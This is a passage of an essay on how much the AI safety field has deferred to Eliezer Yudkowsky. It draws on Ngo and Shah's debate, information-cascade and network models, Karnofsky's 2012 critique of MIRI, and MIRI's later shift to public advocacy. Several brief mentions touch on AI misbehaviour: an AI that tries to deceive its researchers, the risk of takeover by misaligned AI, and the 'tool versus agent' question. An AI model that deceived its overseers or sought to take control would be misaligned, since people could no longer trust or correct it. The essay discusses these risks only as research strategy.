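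One objection Ngo discusses is that compromise is sometimes impossible, as when one adviser says left and the other says right. He thinks this is rare outside artificial examples, since people can usually split a budget, and half the money typically buys each side much more than half of what it wants. He also concedes that delegates need to understand each other well to bargain, and deference was supposed to save people the work of understanding others' views. He still expects the approach to be useful because people have an intuitive sense of what a fair compromise looks like.

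One critic of the essay thought Ngo was wrong to treat each worldview as self-contained. In practice, the critic argued, a worldview includes strong claims about a few things and little about the rest, so people can combine most of Yudkowsky's view with most of Shah's without conflict. Where the two do conflict, as on how hard alignment is, the critic thought people should admit that one of them must be wrong and that they don't yet know which. Ngo replied that people sometimes have to act before they find out. By the end of the exchange, both thought they might mostly agree. The critic's advice is better for someone who can spend a year on the question, but a person with a grant deadline in a few days is better off with Ngo's.

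### Judging advice instead of forecasts

Shah accepted that the parliament was a reasonable way to defer and that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under it. But someone still has to decide each worldview's share of resources. Cutting a share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the total, so Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's record would still matter a lot if it justified such a cut.

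Ngo wanted to base the weights on how good people's past advice would have been for someone like you. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good advice. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress, but only because he believes that everything is predetermined. This person's advice would be useless despite his excellent forecasts. Similarly, someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend much the same work as someone who gives it 50%.

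The two men then scored, out of ten, different kinds of evidence about an expert, based mostly on how closely each kind correlates with giving useful advice.

| Evidence | How easy it is to judge (Shah) | Link to useful advice (Shah) | Link to useful advice (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| A coherent worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
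| Probable effects of past advice | 1 | 7 | No number, but "not that hard to evaluate" |

These are rough impressions, but they show why Ngo and Shah reacted differently to Garfinkel's list of bad forecasts. Ngo thinks calibration is a poor guide because even top experts are often badly calibrated, and because the people who achieve most have aims other than sounding calibrated, such as persuading others to join them. Shah thinks nearly everyone you would consider deferring to already has a coherent worldview, so coherence doesn't help you choose between them.

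Ngo and Shah also disagreed about how easy it is to judge Yudkowsky's past advice. Ngo thought its main effect was that people began technical alignment work much earlier, which both men considered good. Shah agreed that the overall effect was probably positive but had doubts. He said that more than one machine-learning researcher had dismissed the subject to him as something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", that Bostrom might well have written *Superintelligence* anyway, and that Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric may have led people to work on the wrong problems.

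Bensinger added that the visible quality of someone's reasoning, which isn't in the table, is also evidence of how much to trust them. He pointed out that nobody can test claims about AGI with simple experiments today, so anyone who ignores how well a person argues is ignoring most of the available evidence. That seems true, although readers who can't evaluate the arguments can't judge the quality of the reasoning very well either.

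### What weight to give him

Ngo first gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of 10%, then raised it to 15 or 20%. His figure stayed about the same when he took other people's opinions into account, because deference to Yudkowsky and deference to everyone who thinks Yudkowsky is totally wrong cancelled out. Shah thought even a move from 10% to 20% was large, since it would double the time and money that go to the projects Yudkowsky favours.

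The commenter who compared Yudkowsky to Szilard advised moving only part of the way towards Yudkowsky's credences, but treated his criticisms of other people's views differently. Readers should hear those criticisms but not defer to them, the commenter wrote, because Yudkowsky often doesn't seem to listen to others or understand their positions well.

The commenter's suggested conclusion, "we're probably doomed", requires more deference to Yudkowsky than it seems to. If someone gives ten advisers equal weight, and Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom at 99% while the other nine average 20%, the result is about 28%. Yudkowsky would need about 38% of the weight to bring it above 50%. Someone who gives him a tenth of the weight and still thinks doom is likely must be getting most of that belief from other pessimists or from her own reading.

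A person can also rank Yudkowsky very highly but hardly defer to him. Suppose she bases 80% of her view on her own reasoning and gives him half of the remaining weight. He then has 10% of the total, the same as if he were one of ten equally weighted advisers to someone with no opinion of her own. People who argue over whether he deserves "a lot" of deference may be disagreeing about how much weight he should get relative to other advisers, or about how much people should defer to anyone.

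### The newcomer, the funder and the researcher

Newcomers have the best reason to defer, because they can't yet check much, but they also have the most to lose by picking the wrong person. In *Deferring* (2022), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt recommends that people who are starting to learn an established subject assume that what they hear is correct while staying intensely curious about why. He is less sure what to recommend in fields where people don't even agree about what counts as progress, and AI alignment seems to be one of those. He also warns against deferring to what you imagine somebody would say, based on an article you read. Nearly everyone who defers to Yudkowsky does this, since few of them can ask him directly.

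For a newcomer, the probability of doom is probably less important than the reading list. Shah imagined a community organiser who flips a weighted coin to decide whether to send each new person down "the Eliezer track" or another one. Raising the chance of the Eliezer track from 10% to 20% would send twice as many people towards the research Yudkowsky favours, and many of them might stay there for years. A newcomer can guard against this with little effort by reading "AGI Ruin" together with Christiano's reply, and by writing down which of her opinions she has borrowed and from whom.

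The policy approach suits a funder best, because she has to act before she understands everything and, unlike someone choosing a career, she can divide her resources among worldviews. She could let people who share Yudkowsky's worldview choose how to spend a tenth of her AI budget without deciding whether she believes his 99%. She needs to think hard about how much weight to give each worldview, for the reasons Shah gives. Ngo thought in 2022 that doubling a worldview's share of the money would change little in alignment, because nobody knew how to use more funding, but Shah pointed out that the same weights also affect who gets training and which policies people lobby for.

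Ngo and Shah agreed that researchers have the least need for other people's credences. Ngo is most excited about people who act on their own strong worldviews, and he thinks people should defer much less when choosing their work than when donating money. A researcher can use Yudkowsky's writing as a list of problems that a proposed solution has to overcome. For example, she can test whether her method would still work on an AI that was trying to deceive her, and the result doesn't depend on his credence in doom.

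## How much influence one founder should have over a field

Someone who defers to a better-informed adviser is usually more likely to be right. But if everyone in a field defers to the same adviser, they all make his mistakes, and few people are in a position to notice. A level of deference that makes sense for each person can therefore be too high for the field.

### How sensible people go wrong together

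*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), presents the standard model of a deference cascade. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a research strategy, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points the right way, for example, 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people chose but not their signals.

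Suppose Ana goes first and gets a favourable signal, so she adopts the strategy. Ben can infer her signal from her choice. If his own is also favourable, he adopts too, and if it's unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin. Now suppose Ben adopts, but Carla's signal is unfavourable. Ana and Ben would both adopt a good strategy 59.5% of the time and a bad one only 19.5% of the time. Their choices therefore outweigh Carla's signal and leave her 57% sure that the strategy is good, so she adopts it as well.

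Carla would also have adopted it if her signal had been favourable, so Dan learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and copies the others, as does everyone after him. Thousands of people may end up relying on the evidence of two, even though nobody is lazy or afraid to disagree.

The table shows how often a long line of such people settles on the wrong answer, with two other arrangements for comparison. Signals are right 70% of the time except where noted.

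| Arrangement | Chance of ending up wrong |
|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% |
| A long line of people, each seeing only earlier choices | 25% |
| The same line, if the first person's signal is right 71% of the time | 29% |
| The same line, if the first person's signal is right 69% of the time | 20% |
| Eleven people share their signals and go with the majority | 8% |

A leader who knows slightly more than her followers does more harm here than one who knows slightly less. If Ana is slightly better informed than Ben, he always copies her, and so does everyone else. If she is slightly worse informed, he trusts his own signal when they disagree, so later people learn something from his choice.

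If Ana were right 95% of the time, following her would beat every arrangement in the table, so this doesn't make a mediocre founder better than a brilliant one. The damage comes from people giving up their own judgement for a small gain in accuracy. Bikhchandani and colleagues also concede that it is often unrealistic for the first person to decide everything, and that in a more general model she would have disproportionate influence instead.

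People who work on AI risk publish long arguments for their choices, which should make cascades rarer. But an argument helps only if it reflects what its author knows, and when Benson-Tilsen explained his work on decision theory, he left out that he had copied Yudkowsky's choice.

Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later after the villagers decided it tasted worse. Conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters, by contrast, usually gets stronger as more people join. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel suspected that cascades had helped spread excessive fear of AI. If he was right, a modest amount of good public evidence should reduce that fear. It would be harder to change people's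 views if they conformed to avoid losing friends or a job.

### Whether a field should talk less

If copying is the problem, people might do better by hearing less from each other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested this in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model that two economists had devised.

His example has four medical researchers, who each choose between an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that may be better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only two of them try it. Even if the new treatment is better, there is a 16% chance that both trials go badly. If they do and the results are shared, even the most optimistic researcher drops to 46%. All four then use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen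 only her own result, she would have stayed at 56% and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each kind 10,000 times. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group found the truth fastest but was most likely to give up on the better treatment. When members were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, the group was slowest and most reliable. A ring with one member whose results everyone could see fell in between.

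That central member resembles a famous founder. Zollman found that, among all possible networks of up to six people, groups with more connections did worse, but how unequally the connections were distributed made no difference. These results therefore don't show that having a central member causes the harm. Replacing a founder with a forum where everyone reads everyone would make these groups even less reliable.

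The model leaves out most of what people mean by deference. Its simulated researchers share raw results, and none of them believes a claim because of who made it. The benefit of hearing less from each other also depends on the problem being hard. It shrank in later simulations when the new treatment was much better or when each researcher ran more trials, so cutting people off from each other is poor general advice. In *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, Zollman (2010) argues that even conformity, which most people consider bad for finding the truth, can make a group more reliable in some contexts.

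AI strategy is probably closer to the hard cases, since results are rare and ambiguous. But the more useful lesson is that these groups fail because they stop trying the option they know least about, and then get no evidence that could change their minds.

### The option that hardly anyone tried

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen argues that Yudkowsky had several "founder effects" on the people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe because he was the best strategic thinker on the subject. One was that they put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen blames the followers as a group, calling this "a distributed correlated failure, caused by deference".

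The choice between mathematics and persuasion fits Zollman's model quite well. Someone who proves theorems about ideal agents learns nothing about whether a senator would listen to them. If everyone thinks persuasion is slightly less promising, everyone does mathematics, and nobody finds out whether persuasion would have worked.

It's less clear how much the field lost. Bostrom's book reached many AI researchers in 2014, and a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico led to a widely reported open letter the following year, so persuasion wasn't completely neglected. In its history of itself, MIRI dates the much wider discussion of extinction to the success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022. A public campaign in 2010 might have reached hardly anyone. It might also have backfired, because telling people that a technology could take over the world also advertises it.

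Dai disputed the premise that Yudkowsky was the best strategist. Besides Yudkowsky's confident style, which Dai thinks encouraged over-deference, he listed four errors. Yudkowsky aimed to win by building a safe superintelligence first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build one. He thought a small team could win that race even though it would also have to make its AI safe. He greatly underestimated how long problems would take to solve, including decision theory, which Dai considers still far from solved about 16 years later. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky also still focuses too much on a takeover by misaligned AI and too little on other ways AI could go badly.

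The second and third charges look strong. MIRI never came close to building a superintelligence, and it says that by 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic about its research directions. The last charge depends on which dangers turn out to matter most, which nobody knows yet.

Someone had suggested that one of the main effects of Yudkowsky's movement was to draw many young people into AI. Benson-Tilsen challenged this by asking who could have predicted it in 2006 or 2010. The other commenter pointed to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment on LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction made the idea famous, and the commenter thought this should have taught him that treating something as terrifying makes people fixate on it. That seems a weak basis for predicting where thousands of engineers would go to work, though the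 commenter was right that an unforeseeable mistake still does harm.

There is some independent evidence that Dai objected to part of the institute's plan at the time, as he claims. When Holden Karnofsky criticised the institute in 2012, he quoted a comment in which Dai worried that someone would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of "safe", was wrong, which Dai noted happens a lot in cryptography. Dai's foresight would be easier to judge if somebody also listed his objections that turned out to be mistaken.

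### Too much deference or the wrong person

Dai and Benson-Tilsen partly misunderstood each other. Dai took Benson-Tilsen's praise of Yudkowsky as a justification for deferring to him. Benson-Tilsen protested that he had meant the opposite, that people had deferred to the best strategist available and it was still really bad. A reader who tried to mediate thought Dai was objecting to the choice of person and Benson-Tilsen to the amount of deference. Benson-Tilsen answered that Dai had plainly called for less deference in his first comment.

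Dai distinguished between explaining the background to a strategic problem and choosing a direction. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background, but that people had wrongly trusted him about which direction to choose, which also requires thinking of every important consideration and weighing them all well. Benson-Tilsen replied that being good at explaining the background is strong evidence of being good at choosing a direction. He also thought Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to make social victory possible, since his writing had created the community that might now achieve it.

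Other readers proposed the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and a UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as better strategists. Benson-Tilsen thought the first three weren't close to Yudkowsky's level. Habryka, who had never heard of Gill, read a little about him and concluded that he didn't understand AGI. The reader who had nominated Gill pointed to the international agreements on AI he had helped secure, and asked how many policies Yudkowsky had got through. The two were using "strategist" in different senses. Securing a treaty takes people who can negotiate one, even if they understand the danger less well than Yudkowsky does.

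The two complaints also call for different remedies. If a whole field follows one excellent leader who has a 20% chance of overlooking the political route, the field has the same 20% chance of overlooking it. If ten groups choose their own strategies instead, they might be much worse at it, each with a 60% chance of overlooking that route. But if they decide independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is only 0.6%. Finding a better leader reduces how often the field is wrong, but independent judgement does more to prevent everyone from missing the same thing.

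The drawback is that perhaps only four of the ten groups would try the political route, and four small groups may not be enough to achieve anything. Real groups also aren't independent if they have all read the Sequences.

### Karnofsky's outside check

In May 2012 Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell with a co-founder, explained why it would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences but had never met Yudkowsky.

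Karnofsky's first objection was to the plan itself. He thought that even if the institute designed a superintelligence, wrote a proof that its goals were friendly, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the proof, switching the superintelligence on would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

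He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that displays its conclusions instead of acting on them as an "agent" would. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, and he saw no reason why a very intelligent AI couldn't work the same way. He considered the institute's picture of the future so specific that its theory of friendliness would probably turn out to be irrelevant.

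Much of Karnofsky's critique was about the people at the institute. He saw no good evidence for their apparent belief that they were unusually rational. He wrote that enjoyable essays about rationality don't show that their author is rational, just as good essays about basketball don't show that their author can play. He thought this belief made the institute too selective about whom it hired and whose criticism it took seriously. When outsiders rejected its arguments, it tended to blame their reasoning instead of rechecking its own. He also noted that a theft in 2009 had cost it $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

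The institute took much of this well. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and said that the complaints were either correct or about matters the institute had not addressed in clear writing. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't had the ability to run the organisation and had known it. One reader said the institute was the only established organisation they could think of that would have handed control to someone with as little outside status as Muehlhauser.

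The institute did not concede the technical points. Yudkowsky answered that calling an AI a "tool" doesn't make it much easier to get the underlying mathematics right. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. That argument has held up well, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. MIRI ended up much closer to Karnofsky on his first objection, because it no longer wants anyone to attempt what it was then planning.

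Karnofsky also complained that the institute's staff spent too little time on research and seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. This is almost the opposite of Benson-Tilsen's complaint, though both could be right. Muehlhauser explained that the institute had been building a movement to find money and talented people for a research team. The institute did a lot of persuading in those years, but mostly to recruit people to work on building a safe AI.

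### Why the critic changed his mind

Karnofsky later concluded that he had himself deferred too much, to experts whose objections he had only imagined. He explained in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that he had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he treated its lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about it.

This resembles an example that Bikhchandani and colleagues use to explain cascades. A journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper has a reason to reject it too, and that third rejection makes a fourth more likely. In MIRI's case, most of the people imagined as referees hadn't read the work, and someone who refuses to defer to a founder can still be following a crowd.

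Karnofsky changed his mind partly because AI researchers received Bostrom's book far better than he had expected, and none of them used his argument about tools. Machine learning had also changed, and he came to think the newer methods might make agents easier to build than tools and might make it very hard to see how an AI reaches its conclusions. MIRI had also improved its operations. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He also became more willing to take seriously a simple argument with a strange conclusion if he couldn't find a flaw in it.

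His conversion gave the field a large funder that did not depend on Yudkowsky, but it also gave another individual a great deal of influence. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to the judgement of its leaders and programme officers. When respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey named the people they deferred to about AI timelines, several of the most popular choices belonged to the Open Philanthropy circle, so a field that relies less on its founder can still come to defer to its funders.

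### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI has changed course several times. Within about three years of its founding, it dropped its original aim of hastening superhuman AI. From 2013 to 2018 it worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 its leaders began to fear that AI might arrive fairly soon, and MIRI added research that involved more engineering. Progress remained slow, and by 2020 its leaders were looking for another approach. MIRI now says that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", and that the only reasonable response is to stop developing AI until somebody solves alignment.

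The result is close to the social victory that Benson-Tilsen says the field neglected. MIRI (2025) describes two teams. One warns the public, and the other works out how governments could halt the race to superintelligence and has drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supports a little technical alignment research.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was MIRI's main project of 2025. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors have drawn millions of views. Bengio praised it, as did Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and several former directors of the White House National Security Council. In 2012 Karnofsky asked for more impressive endorsements than MIRI could then supply, and by that standard MIRI has improved a lot. But someone can praise a book as important without sharing its authors' near-certainty,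 so the praise isn't a check on Yudkowsky's probabilities.

MIRI says members of Congress have told it that the book influenced their thinking, but that it remains to be seen whether they will act. This is MIRI's account of its own success, given in an appeal for donations. MIRI was also planning to hire someone to measure which arguments work, the kind of feedback Karnofsky had found missing 13 years earlier.

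Whether this corrected the founder effect depends partly on why people joined in. Yudkowsky helped write the case for the old strategy and then for the new one. A footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update says he and Soares believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather make humans smarter first and let them solve the problem. If every alignment researcher now moved into advocacy because Yudkowsky had, the field would repeat its earlier mistake in the opposite direction and neglect technical work just when AI companies most needed it.

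Many alignment researchers work at AI companies or elsewhere, and they have carried on without Yudkowsky's approval. MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025, and it reports receiving $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. The shortfall is weak evidence that donors don't follow him blindly, since they may have had less money or disliked the new plans for their own reasons.

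Influence inside MIRI also seems more widely spread than the book's cover suggests. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have done most of the talking to policymakers and national security officials. In late 2025 Bourgon was invited to testify to a Canadian parliamentary committee, and Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, was invited to speak to a UN scientific advisory board. MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and help others warn their own audiences. A legislator who hears MIRI's case from Scher has less reason to accept or reject it because of Yudkowsky, though Scher may have learned part of it from him.

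The turn to the public corrected the neglect of persuasion, at least at MIRI. It did much less to reduce the institute's dependence on Yudkowsky's view of the danger from AI, because MIRI's whole programme assumes that his view is roughly right.

### What a strong founder is good for

Benson-Tilsen thought it strange for Dai to compare Yudkowsky's movement with a better version of itself instead of with no movement. If no profession is responsible for a danger, somebody has to start worrying about it. Karnofsky was very surprised that an issue this important had received so little attention, and much of that attention came from the community he had once distrusted. He also cites the history of philanthropy, where he found many cases of people doing a great deal of good mainly by thinking hard, without much feedback.

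A founder also gives people something to build on. If five researchers pursue five unrelated ideas, none of them may make progress, whereas all five might if they worked on one decent idea. In 2012, Karnofsky advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. Muehlhauser made a similar point in reply, arguing that the institute would probably be easier to reform than to replace because it had already attracted attention, donors and able people.

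The arguments for one founder having a lot of influence are strongest when a field is small. Five people can't cover every option, but several thousand can pursue a dozen strategies properly, and the thousandth person on the most popular strategy adds much less than the tenth on a neglected one. Yudkowsky's influence was easier to justify in 2005 than in 2020, when there was money to try a political strategy and there were people who could have carried it out.

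Speed is another advantage. In Zollman's simulations, the most connected groups reached the truth in far fewer rounds when they reached it at all. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years might accept more errors for a quicker decision. But Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning it, and if that's true, the field should be more reluctant to trade reliability for speed.

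Coordination doesn't require shared beliefs, since staff can carry out the founder's plan while preferring another. If the plan fails, it helps that they still have their own opinions. An employee who can state her opinion openly is also under less pressure to talk herself into believing in the plan.

### What would help

Benson-Tilsen mainly proposes that people say openly when they are deferring. He thinks the consensus that AGI is less than a decade away is somewhat overconfident, and also less of a consensus than it seems. Suppose twenty people at a meeting say that AGI will arrive within ten years. If seventeen of them add that they are relying on the same two experts, a listener knows to count at most five independent opinions. She can also check whether the experts said so, and direct her criticism at the experts.

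In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen goes further and says that people don't have to stop deferring to avoid such failures, because they "just have to say" that they're deferring. That is too optimistic, because if every researcher in a field admitted to doing mathematics because Yudkowsky did, outsiders would stop overcounting their opinions, but still nobody would be working on treaties. He also wishes that people had been more open to approaches they didn't want to work on themselves or didn't know how to evaluate, and that openness would help more with this problem.

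Admitting deference also recovers only part of the information lost in a cascade. Carla would need to say both that she is copying Ana and Ben and that her own evidence pointed the other way. People would have to report their inside views, however tentative, along with their decisions.

One reader worried that admitting deference might become a way to avoid debate. The reader thought it was healthy to answer a challenge with the best argument for your position and see whether it holds up. They then suggested first giving the actual cause of the belief, followed by the best argument you can think of. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and expected that people could usually do this with practice.

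Saying whether you believe something because of the argument or because you trust Yudkowsky takes little effort, and it helps critics see what might change your mind. If your belief rests on trust in him, refuting the argument won't affect it much, but a bad forecast of his might. However, people often don't know why they believe things. They may also be embarrassed to say "because a famous person thinks so" to a potential employer who prizes independent thought, so the habit will probably spread only if respected people adopt it first.

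Building your own model of the problem is the most thorough remedy, but it takes by far the most effort. Benson-Tilsen urged newcomers to do it, but he also thinks that nobody can stop deferring entirely, and that people can only choose which questions to examine for themselves and in what order. A field could therefore have different people examine different questions. In the cascade model, one well-informed person who acts on her own evidence can reverse a crowd's mistake, and everyone who acts after her benefits from her work.

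Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that groups might decide better if the least informed people went first, though they couldn't see how this would happen spontaneously. The chair of a meeting can arrange it by asking the founder to speak last, but nobody can arrange it for a whole field, because the founder has usually published before anyone else arrives. A research organisation could still ask new staff to write down what they think the main problems are before giving them his reading list. Their answers would often be naive, but occasionally one might include something he missed.

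Garfinkel proposes publicly examining the track records of influential people. The cascade model gives some reason to expect that a little public evidence would help a lot. If each person's private signal is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person in line joins a correct crowd 81% of the time. If the public also receives an average of one new piece of evidence per thousand people, each no more reliable than a single private signal, this rises to 86%. With an average of ten pieces, it rises to 98%.

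AI strategy produces few clear results. Dai wrote the list from memory years later, and most organisations never say in advance what would count as failure, though they could. In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the institute hadn't committed to any clear goals that others could measure it by. MIRI could now write down what it expects governments to have done by 2028 if its campaign is working, and what it will try instead if they haven't done it.
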